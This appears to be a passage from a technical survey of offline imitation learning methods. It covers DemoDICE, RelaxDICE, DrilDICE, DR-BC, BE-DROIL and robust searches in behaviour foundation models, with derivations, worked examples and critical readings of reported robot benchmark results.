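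| Task | Cloning the expert data only | DemoDICE | RelaxDICE | RelaxDICE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 17.8 | 47.9 | 53.4 | 56.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.9 | 37.6 | 39.2 | 43.2 |
| Walker2D | 8.5 | 51.0 | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Ant | −8.3 | 48.3 | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| Hammer | 4.8 | 11.8 | 20.7 | 22.1 |
| Relocate | 0.2 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 48.9 |

Most of the improvement over plain cloning comes from using the supplementary data with suitable weights, which DemoDICE also does. RelaxDICE beat DemoDICE in 20 of the 22 settings, and its average score was 20% higher. The paper reports a gain of over 30%, but that figure takes the better of the two RelaxDICE versions in each setting. In many settings, the difference between the methods is smaller than the uncertainty over five training runs.

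A more practical difference is sensitivity to α. When Yu and colleagues raised α from 0.05 to 0.5 on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, RelaxDICE's scores hardly changed while DemoDICE's fell considerably, as the two-pair example suggests. α is hard to tune from recordings alone, because comparing the resulting policies usually requires running them.

None of these divergences, bounds or penalties limits the effect of a perturbed observation, because they all compare policies that see the true state. A perfect copy of the steep lane-keeping policy −1.8s has zero divergence from the original under all of them, but misreadings of 0.12 metres can still take the vehicle out of its lane.

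## DrilDICE: an f-divergence penalty for biased demonstration data

DemoDICE and RelaxDICE rely on expert recordings in which each state appears about as often as the expert visits it. Seo and colleagues designed DrilDICE (NeurIPS 2024) for biased recordings, in which the expert chose every action but the states may come from any distribution d_D.

The DrilDICE paper adapts an example by Ross and Bagnell to show how misleading biased demonstration data can be. Suppose a task has three states and lasts 100 steps. The expert leaves the first state at once and then stays in the second, earning a reward of 1 at every step. The clone makes a mistake in the first state with probability 0.1, after which it stays in the third state and earns nothing, so it loses 10 of 100 points on average. The expert spends 1% of its time in the first state, so the clone's error rate on the expert's states is 0.001,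 and the eT² bound gives 0.001 × 100² = 10, which equals the actual average loss. But if only 0.01% of the recordings come from the first state, the measured error rate is 0.00001, and the same formula gives 0.1 instead of 10.

Giving the recordings from the first state 100 times their usual weight would fix this. In general, the right weight is the density ratio d_E(s)/d_D(s), but biased recordings don't directly show how often the expert visits each state.

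### Weighting recordings by their loss

One option is to prepare for the worst case. Let C(s) be the clone's loss at state s, which is ℓ(π(s), π_E(s)). Training then solves

minimise over π: max over d of [E over s from d of C(s) − α · D_f(d ‖ d_D)].

The inner maximisation shifts probability towards states where the clone does badly. The penalty limits how far d can move from the data. If the penalty is the KL divergence, the worst-case distribution is

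d(s) proportional to d_D(s) · exp(C(s)/α).

This follows because, at the maximum, moving a little probability from one state to another cannot increase the objective. Adding probability at s changes the objective at a rate of C(s) − α log(d(s)/d_D(s)) − α, so this rate must be the same at every state.

Suppose the data contain four states equally often, with losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, and α = 0.5. The exponential factor is 1.22 for each of the first three states and 7.39 for the last. The last state's weight therefore rises from 0.25 to 7.39/(3 × 1.22 + 7.39) = 0.67, and the average loss rises from 0.325 to 0.70.

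A large α leaves the data almost unchanged. At α = 5 the last state's share is 0.29, and as α grows further the method approaches ordinary cloning. A small α puts nearly all the weight on the worst state, with a share above 0.999 at α = 0.1. Seo and colleagues use two related methods as baselines: AW-BC, which has no penalty (equivalent to α = 0), and DR-BC, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the total variation distance from the data.

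These weights depend only on how often a state appears in the data and how large the loss is there. Even if the expert almost never visits the fourth state, training will still concentrate on it.

### Adding the flow constraint

DrilDICE considers only distributions that satisfy the Bellman flow constraint. This shrinks the set of possible worst cases without excluding the expert's own distribution, which satisfies the constraint.

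Suppose a car starts in a driveway, moves to a side street at the next step, and is on the main road from then on. With γ = 0.9, the driveway must have probability 0.1, the side street 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the main road the remaining 0.81. If the recordings contain all three places equally often, their weights must be 0.3, 0.27 and 2.43, whatever the clone's losses are.

This holds more generally because the recordings contain only the expert's action in each state. Any reweighting of them therefore still describes the expert's policy, and the flow constraint has only one solution for a fixed policy. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) point out the same uniqueness in reinforcement learning in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If the expert is deterministic and the data cover all its states, exact optimisation over reweighted recordings must return d_E, whether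 it searches for the worst case, searches for the best case or matches distributions as DemoDICE does.

The loss can still affect the weights in practice because the optimisation is not exact. In a continuous task hardly any state occurs twice, so no reweighting of the recordings can balance every state. A neural network enforces the balance only approximately, across similar states. This allows a range of possible weights, and the worst-case objective determines which ones the method uses.

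### From multipliers to weights

DrilDICE computes its weights without a model of the dynamics, in much the same way as DemoDICE. Let w(s, a) = d(s, a)/d_D(s, a) be the weight of a recorded pair, let ρ₀ be the distribution of starting states, and give the flow constraint at each state a multiplier ν(s). Adding the constraints to the objective, each times its multiplier, gives the Lagrangian

(1 − γ) · E over s from ρ₀ of ν(s) + E over the data of [w(s, a) · e(s, a) − α f(w(s, a))],

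where e(s, a) = C(s) + γ · (average of ν at the next state) − ν(s).

The term e(s, a) is the total effect of adding probability to the pair (s, a), apart from the penalty. The extra probability adds the loss C(s), subtracts ν(s) by changing the balance at s, and adds γ times the average of ν over the next states by increasing the flow into them. If e were zero everywhere, ν(s) would be the total discounted loss from s onwards when the expert is acting.

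For a given ν, the maximisation separates into one small problem per recorded pair. Setting the derivative e − αf′(w) to zero and ruling out negative weights gives

w = max(0, (f′)⁻¹(e/α)).

The algorithm then minimises the resulting expression over ν. The derivative with respect to ν(s) is the imbalance at s, so the flow constraint holds at the minimum. Maximising over w first is valid because the problem is concave in w, provided some reweighting with positive weights satisfies the constraint.

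Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. The algorithm computes the current policy's losses, takes a gradient step on ν, recalculates the weights, and takes a step on the policy to reduce the weighted loss, which is the average of w(s, a)C(s) over the data. Training needs only recorded triples of state, action and next state.

One of two approximations that distort the weights is computing e from the single next state in each record, when it requires the average over all possible next states. Suppose the penalty is the KL divergence and e/α is 1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on the next state. The correct weight uses the average of these values, which is 0, but the average of the two computed weights is 54% higher than the correct weight because the exponential function that gives the weights curves upwards. Kim and colleagues reduce this bias by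 first training an additional function to estimate the average. The bias does not affect the robot results below, since those simulators have no randomness.

Recordings also contain few starting states, so in the robot experiments Seo and colleagues averaged ν over all recorded states instead. This amounts to assuming that a run can start from any recorded state. In the driveway example, the three probabilities would become 0.03, 0.06 and 0.90, and the expert's true distribution would no longer satisfy the constraint.

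Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that current reinforcement learning methods based on similar dual problems also estimate the density ratio incorrectly. Kim and colleagues trace the error in one group of methods to a shortcut that ignores how ν at the next state affects the gradient. The resulting weights correct the policy's choice of actions but violate the flow constraint. The published version of DrilDICE does not use this shortcut.

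### Three penalties compared

The choice of f determines how sharply the weights respond to e. Total variation itself doesn't work in the formula for w, because the slope of ½|u − 1| jumps from −½ to ½ and so has no inverse. Seo and colleagues smooth out the jump by using

f(u) = ½ log cosh(u − 1), which gives w = max(0, 1 + artanh(2e/α)).

They call this the soft total variation distance. The χ² divergence, with f(u) = ½(u − 1)², gives w = max(0, 1 + e/α), and the KL divergence gives w = exp(e/α − 1).

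The table shows the share of the last state in the four-state example, again without the flow constraint.

| α | χ² | KL | Soft total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | above 0.999 | 1 |

Soft total variation concentrates the weight much more at the same α, partly because it is a weaker penalty. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* proves that it never exceeds ordinary total variation. Soft total variation also gives zero weight to any pair for which e is below about −0.38α. Kim and colleagues warn that a policy gets no training in states with zero weight, which wastes data. The KL divergence never reduces a weight to zero.

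Another problem with the formula for soft total variation is that artanh is defined only between −1 and 1, so e must lie between −α/2 and α/2. Values below this range are harmless because the correct weight there is zero. But if e exceeds α/2, no correct weight exists, because the slope of f never reaches ½ and increasing w therefore increases w·e − αf(w) without limit. Exact minimisation over ν would avoid such values, but a gradient step can overshoot. With α = 0.0001, the smallest value in the robot experiments, e has to stay below 0.00005. The paper gives no rule for larger values, so an implementation needs some kind of cap.

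The experiments also use a soft χ² divergence, whose weights are 1 + e/α for positive e and exp(e/α) for negative e. The paper's table of divergences lists a different formula, which gives negative weights when e is below −α.

### What the penalised loss bounds

Let W be the largest value of E over s from d of C(s) − αD_f(d ‖ d_D) among all stationary distributions d. No individual stationary distribution can have a value above this maximum, so for every such d

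E over s from d of C(s) ≤ W + α · D_f(d ‖ d_D).

In particular, this holds for the expert's distribution d_E. If C(s) is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, Ross and Bagnell's result implies that T² times the right-hand side also bounds the loss of return.

In the four-state example with the KL penalty, α = 0.5 and no flow constraint, W is 0.508. If the expert spends 70% of its time in the last state and 10% in each of the others, the clone's true average loss is 0.73. The KL divergence from the data is 0.446, so the bound is 0.508 + 0.5 × 0.446 = 0.731, almost equal to the true loss. If the expert instead spends 70% of its time in the first state, the true loss is 0.19 but the bound is still 0.731.

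The bound also depends on α. In both cases it is 0.91 at α = 0.1 and 1.26 at α = 2. Choosing the best α requires the divergence between the expert's distribution d_E and the data, which one can't measure directly because d_E is unknown. So the inequality gives a reason to minimise W, but an engineer can't use it to calculate the clone's actual loss.

DrilDICE also gives no protection in states missing from the data. If the expert visits such a state, the KL and χ² divergences are infinite. Total variation stays finite, but the recordings don't show the expert's action there, so the algorithm can't measure the loss. Reweighting doesn't help either. In the driveway example, no set of weights could satisfy the flow constraint if the side street were missing from the data.

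The clone's own distribution is also stationary, but the inequality gives no useful bound on its compounding errors when actions are continuous. D_f compares state-action pairs, and the recordings contain only the expert's actions, so whenever the clone chooses a different action, it creates a pair that is not in the data. With continuous actions this happens almost all the time, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

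Finite data weaken the bound further, because uneven weights make the sample effectively smaller. A standard estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². In the four-state example with α = 0.5, 1,000 recordings are equivalent to about 520 equally weighted ones with the KL penalty and 250 with soft total variation.

When optimisation is approximate but the averages are exact, an imperfect ν can only overestimate W, so the bound becomes looser but still holds. The weighted training loss, however, can fall well below W because it uses weights computed for an earlier policy. Suppose an update lowers the loss in the fourth state from 1.0 to 0.1 but raises it in the first from 0.1 to 0.8. Under the old weights, the average loss falls from 0.70 to 0.18. With weights recalculated for the new policy, it is 0.50.

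### Four Rooms

Seo and colleagues first tested DrilDICE in Four Rooms, a small grid world in which a deterministic expert walks from a start to a goal. They resampled the expert's data so that one of the four rooms, or one of the four directions of movement, made up 40% of the records. They also added one record for every state. They ran each of the eight settings 50 times and tested each policy on 100 episodes. In this experiment, they used the KL penalty and computed the weights only once, from the losses of a policy trained by ordinary behaviour cloning.

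One of the baselines, OptiDICE-BC, uses the same constraint and penalty as DrilDICE but reverses the sign of the loss, so it searches for the best case instead of the worst. This baseline is a check for side effects of the implementation. The table gives the average score in the worst quarter of episodes for five of the eight settings, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100.

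| Set to 40% of the data | Original share | Cloning | DemoDICE | AW-BC | DR-BC | Best-case weighting | DrilDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 34% | 63.4 | 66.5 | 63.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 80.2 |
| Room 3 | 9% | 55.3 | 59.6 | 55.5 | 55.9 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| Moves up | 8% | 43.9 | 51.0 | 43.4 | 43.9 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Moves left | 2% | 61.6 | 62.2 | 64.4 | 61.6 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Moves right | 45% | 72.2 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 78.1 |

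When the data had too many recordings from Room 3, ordinary cloning learned the right action in 26 of that room's 27 states but did worse elsewhere. DrilDICE raised the score in the worst quarter of episodes from 55.3 to 80.2 and the average over all episodes from 88.5 to 95.0. It had the highest score on both measures in all eight settings. However, it chose wrong actions slightly more often than best-case weighting in the two settings that changed the shares of Room 1 and of moves to the right.

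Most of the improvement does not depend on weighting for the worst case. In the Room 3 setting, best-case weighting gained 21.5 points over cloning and DrilDICE gained 24.9, a difference of about one standard error. This fits the argument that the flow constraint largely determines the weights. But DemoDICE, run without supplementary data, has the same exact solution and gained only 4.3 points, so the details of the approximation must matter a lot too. One likely reason is that the models were linear functions of only 25 features, far too few to balance every state separately.

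Correcting the bias doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either, because Room 1's share rose only from 34% to 40%, yet DrilDICE gained 17 points. The comparison with DR-BC is less informative than it looks. Seven of the ten limits on total variation that Seo and colleagues tried for DR-BC were 1 or higher, and these have no effect because total variation can never exceed 1.

### Walking robots with biased recordings

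The larger tests, also from 2024, used expert recordings of three simulated robots from D4RL, a public benchmark. The robots were Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Seo and colleagues biased the data in three ways and trained each method five times per setting. They used soft total variation for both DrilDICE and best-case weighting, and added a complete expert run to the sampled data to improve coverage.

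The first scenario divides the recordings into two groups by how close the state or the action is to a reference point. The nearer group makes up 10%, 50% or 90% of the training data. With three robots, this gives 18 settings. The table shows each robot's average over its six settings, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Robot | Cloning | DemoDICE | AW-BC | DR-BC | Best-case weighting | DrilDICE |
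|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 26.3 | 26.0 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 12.4 | 55.9 |
| Walker2D | 24.2 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 34.2 | 6.5 | 69.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 36.1 | 27.2 | 30.0 | 23.5 | 4.6 | 46.0 |

DrilDICE had the highest score in 17 of the 18 settings in the paper's table, although the paper's text reports 14 of 15. The exception is HalfCheetah with 10% of the data from the nearer group of states, where AW-BC scored 53.2 and DrilDICE 52.5. The gains on Walker2D are far larger than the variation between training runs. The gains are less certain in some HalfCheetah settings, such as one where DrilDICE scored 29.2 and ordinary cloning 25.9, with standard errors of 4.6 and 3.4.

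DR-BC beat ordinary cloning in only half of the settings, so emphasising high-loss states does not reliably help by itself. The flow constraint alone was not enough either, since best-case weighting with soft total variation averaged 7.9 over the 18 settings, compared with 28.9 for ordinary cloning and 57.0 for DrilDICE. Part of this failure comes from soft total variation, as best-case weighting averaged 22.1 with the soft χ² divergence. DrilDICE averaged 40.5 with soft χ², which is still better than ordinary cloning, but by less than half the original margin.

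Seo and colleagues suggest that soft total variation helps by focusing training on the samples with the largest long-term errors. This is plausible because soft total variation responds sharply to e. But they tried the same four values of α for every task, and the strength of the penalty at a given α can differ between choices of f, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of f's shape.

The second scenario changed which steps of each expert run appeared in the data. The table lists the scores for ordinary cloning first, followed by those for DrilDICE.

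| Recorded steps | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 28.9 → 45.4 | 29.0 → 81.2 | 33.7 → 44.2 |
| Mostly early | 31.0 → 45.6 | 61.5 → 84.3 | 72.7 → 77.1 |
| Mostly late | 26.8 → 34.7 | 8.1 → 48.2 | 2.4 → 5.7 |
| Mostly middle | 27.7 → 25.6 | 6.7 → 52.6 | 2.0 → 5.5 |

DrilDICE had the highest score in 11 of the 12 settings in the main comparison. The exception was Hopper with mostly middle steps, where DemoDICE scored 38.7 and both ordinary cloning and AW-BC scored 27.7. The count depends on the divergence used for best-case weighting. With soft χ², best-case weighting beat the main version of DrilDICE in three of the four Hopper settings, for example by 48.4 to 34.7 with mostly late steps. Including those results would leave DrilDICE with nine wins out of 12, but the Hopper scores vary so much between training runs that the order of the methods there is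 uncertain.

On HalfCheetah, every method failed when the data contained mostly middle or mostly late steps, scoring no higher than 6. With mostly early steps, even ordinary cloning scored 72.7. A likely reason is that the middle and late data contain few examples of accelerating from a standstill. DrilDICE can give those few examples more weight, but it can't supply the missing ones.

The large gain on Walker2D with evenly spread steps is surprising because this sampling does little to distort how often each state appears. DrilDICE also learned from fewer demonstrations than the other methods when Seo and colleagues trained on complete expert runs. It may therefore help with small data sets in general, not just biased ones.

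In the third scenario, the learner received short, unbroken segments of expert runs, which tended to come from early in the run. Seo and colleagues used 10 to 50 segments for Hopper and Walker2D and 50 to 250 for HalfCheetah. DrilDICE's average score rose steadily with the number of segments, and its action error was similar to or lower than the other methods'. Its scores in the worst quarter of episodes were less consistent on Walker2D. When the recordings came from a mediocre policy instead of an expert, DrilDICE and DR-BC were both competitive with the other methods.

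In these experiments, action error also correlated only weakly with return. A clone with a lower error therefore doesn't necessarily walk better, which limits the practical value of the bound on the loss. The weak correlation also makes α hard to choose from recordings alone, as it is for DemoDICE, and Seo and colleagues do not report how they chose α.

### Follow-ups without a direct comparison

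Later work has reused parts of DrilDICE but has not shown how well DrilDICE works on biased recordings. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* uses its flow constraint, weight formula and soft total variation to handle changed dynamics. The paper discusses DrilDICE but compares its own method only with ordinary cloning and DR-BC.

Other offline imitation studies use DemoDICE rather than DrilDICE as a baseline. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) compares its method with DemoDICE and several others on D4RL. *DexDICE* (2026), which also estimates density ratios, uses a version of DemoDICE as one of four baselines in one experiment. DrilDICE's scores on biased data therefore still come only from the researchers who developed it.

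## Divergence limits when the dynamics change after training

DrilDICE assumes that the system in use behaves as it did during recording. A car with worn tyres breaks this assumption even if the recordings are complete and unbiased. The demonstrations then come from one transition model, T°, and the clone has to drive under another, T. To keep the problem manageable, we can assume that T is close to T°, in the sense that for every state s and action a

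TV(T(·|s, a), T°(·|s, a)) ≤ r,

where TV is total variation. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Behavioral Cloning for Robust Imitation Learning*, introduced the problem of cloning an expert for such changes using only recordings from T°. The learner solves

minimise over π: max over T within r of T° of E over s from d_T of ℓ(π(s), π_E(s)).

Here d_T is the expert's stationary distribution under T, not the clone's. The adversary picks the dynamics that take the expert to the states where the clone copies it worst. The learner has data only from T°, so Panaganti and colleagues' method, DR-BC, replaces the set of transition models with a set of state distributions around the recorded distribution.

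### From changed transitions to changed states

The Bellman flow constraint shows how large the new set has to be. Let P(d) be the distribution of the next state when the current state has distribution d and the expert acts under T, and let P°(d) be the same under T°. With starting distribution ρ₀ and d° as the expert's distribution under T°,

d_T = (1 − γ)ρ₀ + γP(d_T) and d° = (1 − γ)ρ₀ + γP°(d°).

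Subtracting gives

d_T − d° = γ[P(d_T) − P(d°)] + γ[P(d°) − P°(d°)].

Let D be the total variation between d_T and d°. The first bracket applies the same transitions to two distributions, which can't move them further apart, so it contributes at most γD. The second contributes at most γr. Hence D ≤ γD + γr, or

D ≤ γr/(1 − γ).

For the distribution over triples of state, action and next state, the last transition adds another r, and the bound becomes r/(1 − γ).

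With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.01, this bound is 1. Total variation never exceeds 1, so at this radius or any larger one, the set contains all distributions.

The derivation is wasteful because it adds up the errors of all steps, although two runs can only separate for the first time once. If we pair a run under T with one under T°, they can stay identical with probability at least 1 − r at each step, and so through t + 1 steps with probability at least (1 − r)ᵗ⁺¹. Averaging over t with the discount weights gives, for triples,

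D ≤ r/(1 − γ + γr).

This bound is exact for a system that breaks down with probability r at each step and then stays in a state that T° never reaches. The bound is below 1 whenever r is below 1.

| r, at γ = 0.99 | r/(1 − γ) | r/(1 − γ + γr) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.92 |

Total variation has a more basic problem that a better conversion doesn't solve. In a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo, even a slight increase in gravity changes the next state, which gives a total variation of 1. A set with r below 1 therefore excludes such changes. This kind of set suits random systems in which familiar outcomes become more or less likely. For example, a wheel that slips on 3% of steps instead of 2% needs only r = 0.01.

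### The training loss of DR-BC

DR-BC prepares for the worst distribution within total variation ρ of the recorded states. If C(s) is the clone's loss at s, that distribution takes probability ρ from the states with the lowest loss and gives it to the state with the highest loss, C_max. The resulting expected loss equals

min over λ of [λ + E over the data of max(0, C(s) − λ) + ρ · max(0, C_max − λ)].

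The best λ is the loss level that separates the fraction ρ of the data with the lowest loss from the rest. In the earlier example of four equally common states with losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, a radius of 0.3 raises the last state's share from 0.25 to 0.55 and the average loss from 0.325 to 0.595. With a radius of 0.75 or more, the average depends only on the last state.

With ρ = γr/(1 − γ), this quantity is an upper bound on the clone's average disagreement with the expert under every allowed T, provided T keeps the expert within the recorded states. This condition can fail because, as *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) points out, a total-variation set can include transitions to next states that are impossible under the original model. Like DrilDICE, DR-BC gives no protection in such states. The bound also covers only the states the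 expert would visit, so it doesn't limit how far the clone's own errors compound.

In 2023 Panaganti and colleagues reported that DR-BC withstood changes to the model's parameters on several MuJoCo tasks. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* later followed their test protocol, using radii of 0.2 for Hopper, 0.3 for HalfCheetah, 0.5 for Walker2D and 0.6 for Ant. If these radii limit shifts in the state distribution, as *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* assumes, Ant's 0.6 corresponds to r = 0.006 under the simple conversion. Training then ignores the 60% of the data that the policy copies best, but the uncertainty set allows only a 0.6% chance per step of a different outcome.

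### Restricting the adversary to possible dynamics

Many distributions near the data could not arise from the expert acting under any dynamics. The balance-equation method, BE-DROIL (November 2025), excludes them with the Bellman flow constraint. It works with the distribution d(s, a, s′) over triples, which makes unknown dynamics tractable. Any triple distribution that satisfies the constraint defines its own transition model, T(s′|s, a) = d(s, a, s′)/d(s, a), so the algorithm never needs T separately.

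The adversary maximises the clone's expected loss over such distributions, subject to D_f(d ‖ d°) ≤ ρ. The solution has the same form as in DrilDICE, but each recorded triple gets its own weight, w(s, a, s′). A multiplier Q(s, a) replaces ν(s) in e, and the multiplier τ for the divergence limit replaces the penalty weight α. The designer sets α in DrilDICE, but here the radius ρ is fixed and the algorithm fits τ along with Q.

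The adversary can change the dynamics because each next state has its own weight. If a wheel slipped in 2% of the recorded transitions, doubling the weight of those transitions represents a road where it slips about 4% of the time. DrilDICE isn't meant to change the dynamics, but its shortcut of computing e from the single recorded next state has much the same effect when the dynamics are random.

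In a deterministic system, however, each state-action pair has only one recorded outcome, so the adversary has no transition probabilities to change. Every reweighting still has dynamics T°, and only the expert's original distribution satisfies the flow constraint. Exact optimisation would therefore give ordinary behaviour cloning, whatever the radius. The MuJoCo experiments with BE-DROIL use deterministic dynamics, so any gain there must come from finite data, approximate optimisation or other differences in training.

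### Which divergences qualify

To derive the radius from r, the method needs a divergence that total variation controls. The paper's condition is that for some constant α

f(u) ≤ α · ½|u − 1| for all u ≥ 0,

which gives D_f ≤ αr/(1 − γ). As in DrilDICE, f must also have an invertible derivative. Soft total variation meets both requirements, with α = 1, and the experiments use it.

The KL and χ² divergences appear in the paper's table of options but don't satisfy the condition for any α, because u log u and ½(u − 1)² grow faster than any multiple of |u − 1|. A small change in total variation can therefore produce an arbitrarily large KL divergence, so r doesn't determine a KL radius. The squared Hellinger distance satisfies the condition with α = 2.

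The condition keeps the slope of f at or below α/2, so the weight formula has no finite solution once e reaches ατ/2. Soft total variation already had this problem in DrilDICE, and every other divergence that meets the condition has it too.

Soft total variation also has a lower maximum than total variation. Its f is ½ log cosh 1 ≈ 0.217 at u = 0, and the slope of f never exceeds ½, so the divergence is at most 0.217 + 0.5 = 0.717. A constraint with a larger radius excludes nothing. Under the simple conversion with γ = 0.99, this happens once r reaches 0.0072.

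### The balance-equation experiments

The November 2025 tests used Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant, with 2,000 to 8,000 expert samples per robot. After training, the researchers changed physical properties such as gravity, joint stiffness, damping, friction and the range of motor commands, and ran each policy for 100 episodes per setting.

As the changes grew, the return of ordinary cloning dropped sharply, while DR-BC's declined more slowly. BE-DROIL did best on Hopper, Ant and Walker2D. On HalfCheetah it did best when the back joint became stiffer, but its return fell more steeply with extra damping and friction. The paper attributes this to tuning, since DR-BC used a separate radius and learning rate for each robot, while BE-DROIL used one configuration tuned on Ant. Preliminary retuning closed most of the gap.

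These results favour BE-DROIL as a whole, but they don't show that its adversary is responsible. BE-DROIL used a stochastic policy with ReLU activations, trained for one million steps in batches of 512. DR-BC and ordinary cloning used tanh activations and trained for two million steps in batches of 256. Running BE-DROIL with a radius of zero would have separated the effect of the divergence limit from these differences.

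### Robust search in a behaviour foundation model

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (May 2026) applies both kinds of set to behaviour foundation models, which learn many behaviours in advance, without rewards, from recordings of undirected exploration. Two networks, F and B, give the estimate F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) of how often a policy will visit state s′ after taking action a in state s. The vector z selects the policy and has 50 components in the experiments. To copy an expert, the method keeps the networks fixed and searches for the z whose policy best matches the demonstrations.

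The robust versions change only this search. RBFM-Light uses DR-BC's total-variation loss on states, described above. RBFM-Heavy uses the flow constraint and soft total variation on triples, as BE-DROIL does. The pretraining data still come from a single set of dynamics, so a robust search can only choose among behaviours that the model learned under those dynamics.

Both versions use a radius of 0.8. RBFM-Light computes its loss on batches of 512 recordings, so in each batch the worst-copied recording gets an extra 80% of the total weight and the best-copied 80% of recordings get none. That would be risky when training a large network, but is perhaps tolerable when only 50 numbers can change.

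For RBFM-Heavy, a radius of 0.8 is above the maximum of soft total variation, so the limit excludes nothing. The researchers tried radii from 0.2 to 1.0 for a jumping quadruped on softened ground. Smaller radii gave higher returns on normal ground but a sharp drop on soft ground, and they judged 0.8 the best compromise. With exact optimisation, 0.8 and 1.0 would give the same policy, so any difference must come from the training process, such as how quickly τ falls during the 5,000 steps.

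The main experiments covered twelve tasks on a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a cheetah-like runner. The robots faced changes such as gravity up to 35% stronger, double the body mass or extra friction in every joint. Each search used four demonstrations, and the results average five random seeds with 100 episodes each. RBFM-Heavy had the highest return in most settings and RBFM-Light came second. The ordinary search's return fell the most, and the gaps widened as the changes grew. On the cheetah, moderate joint friction reduced the ordinary search's return almost to zero, while RBFM-Heavy still ran reasonably well. The ranking was fairly consistent, but the paper plots returns for each task and does not report an average gain.

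Some changes made all the policies collapse, such as cutting the quadruped's range of motor commands too far. The ranking of the methods also depended on pretraining. On one walker task, it was unclear with 100,000 recorded transitions and became consistent only at a million.

The paper also compares these methods with DR-BC and BE-DROIL on a walker with added mass. All the foundation-model methods did much better at normal and moderate mass, and the robust ones stayed ahead at every mass tested. The comparison favours the foundation-model methods, because a pretrained foundation model generated the demonstrations. The expert's behaviour was probably close to something the search could select, while DR-BC and BE-DROIL had to learn it from four demonstrations. Speed is a clearer advantage. After about 14 hours of pretraining shared across all tasks, a robust search took 5 or 10 minutes per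 task, compared with more than five hours for DR-BC or BE-DROIL.

### What the sets contain

To see how much the sets differ, suppose a car is either in its lane or at the edge of the road. In the recordings, it drifts from the lane to the edge on 5% of steps, and the expert always brings it back on the next step. If runs start in the lane and γ = 0.99, the expert spends 4.7% of its time at the edge. Now let every transition probability change by up to r = 0.05.

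| Set of distributions | Largest possible share of time at the edge |
|---|---|
| Produced by transition models within r | 9.4% |
| DR-BC's set, radius γr/(1 − γ) | 100% |
| DR-BC's set, radius γr/(1 − γ + γr) | 88% |
| BE-DROIL's set with soft total variation | 50% |

DR-BC would train for a car that is always at the edge, although the expert leaves the edge almost at once under every allowed model. BE-DROIL rules this out, because every recorded visit to the edge ends with a return to the lane. But its divergence limit applies to the whole distribution, not to each transition, so the adversary can still make the car drift out on every step that it starts in the lane. BE-DROIL also leaves out the possibility, present in some allowed models, that the car occasionally fails to return from the edge, because the recordings contain no such transition to reweight.

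Both methods are therefore far more conservative here than the original problem requires. This is a drawback when the clone can't copy the expert everywhere, because improving accuracy at the edge may then reduce accuracy in the lane, where the car spends at least 90% of its time.

Engineers rarely have the knowledge needed to choose a smaller radius by hand. They might know that tyres lose a fifth of their grip over a year, but converting that into a total variation distance at every state and action requires a probabilistic model of the car. The published radii were tuned instead, separately for each robot with DR-BC, on Ant with BE-DROIL, and on the jumping quadruped with RBFM-Heavy. Tuning for robustness requires running policies under changed dynamics, which a learner with only the original recordings can't do.

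### Whether to copy the expert at all

In all these methods, a clone that matches the expert exactly has zero loss under every transition model. If training can find such a clone, the robust and ordinary objectives have the same solution. Otherwise, the divergence limit changes only where the clone makes its mistakes.

Yet the expert's action may be wrong under the new dynamics. Suppose the steering response changes, so that the car's next offset is s + ba instead of s + a. The expert policy a = −0.5s then multiplies the offset by 1 − 0.5b at each step. With b = 0.2, each step leaves 90% of the offset instead of 50%. With b = 4.5, the factor is −1.25, so the offset switches sides and grows at each step until the car leaves the road. A perfect clone behaves the same way, even though its imitation loss is zero. A driver who knew the new dynamics would steer by −0.5s/b, which halves the offset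 at each step as before.

Copying the old action is reasonable as long as the expert's policy still works after the change. In this example, the expert still brings the car back to the centre for any b between 0 and 4. The remaining problem is that the car may spend more time in states with few recordings, which reweighting can help correct.

For larger changes in the dynamics, the learner needs a different target. *Robust Imitation Learning Against Variations In Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and Jung, 2022) trains the learner to imitate several experts, each acting in a different sample of the dynamics, so the demonstrations show how the right action changes with the dynamics. This requires an expert for each sample and interaction with the environments during training.

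*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, which adds an adaptive controller to a TaSIL clone, aims to reproduce the expert's trajectories instead of its actions. It measures success by the total imitation gap, which compares the clone's runs in the real, uncertain system with the expert's runs in the original one, and allows for different starting states and random disturbances. With b = 0.2, matching the expert's path requires steering by −2.5s, five times as hard as the expert did. The adaptive controller can detect while driving that the car has moved too little and steer further to compensate, but it needs a model of the original dynamics to calculate how far the car should have moved.
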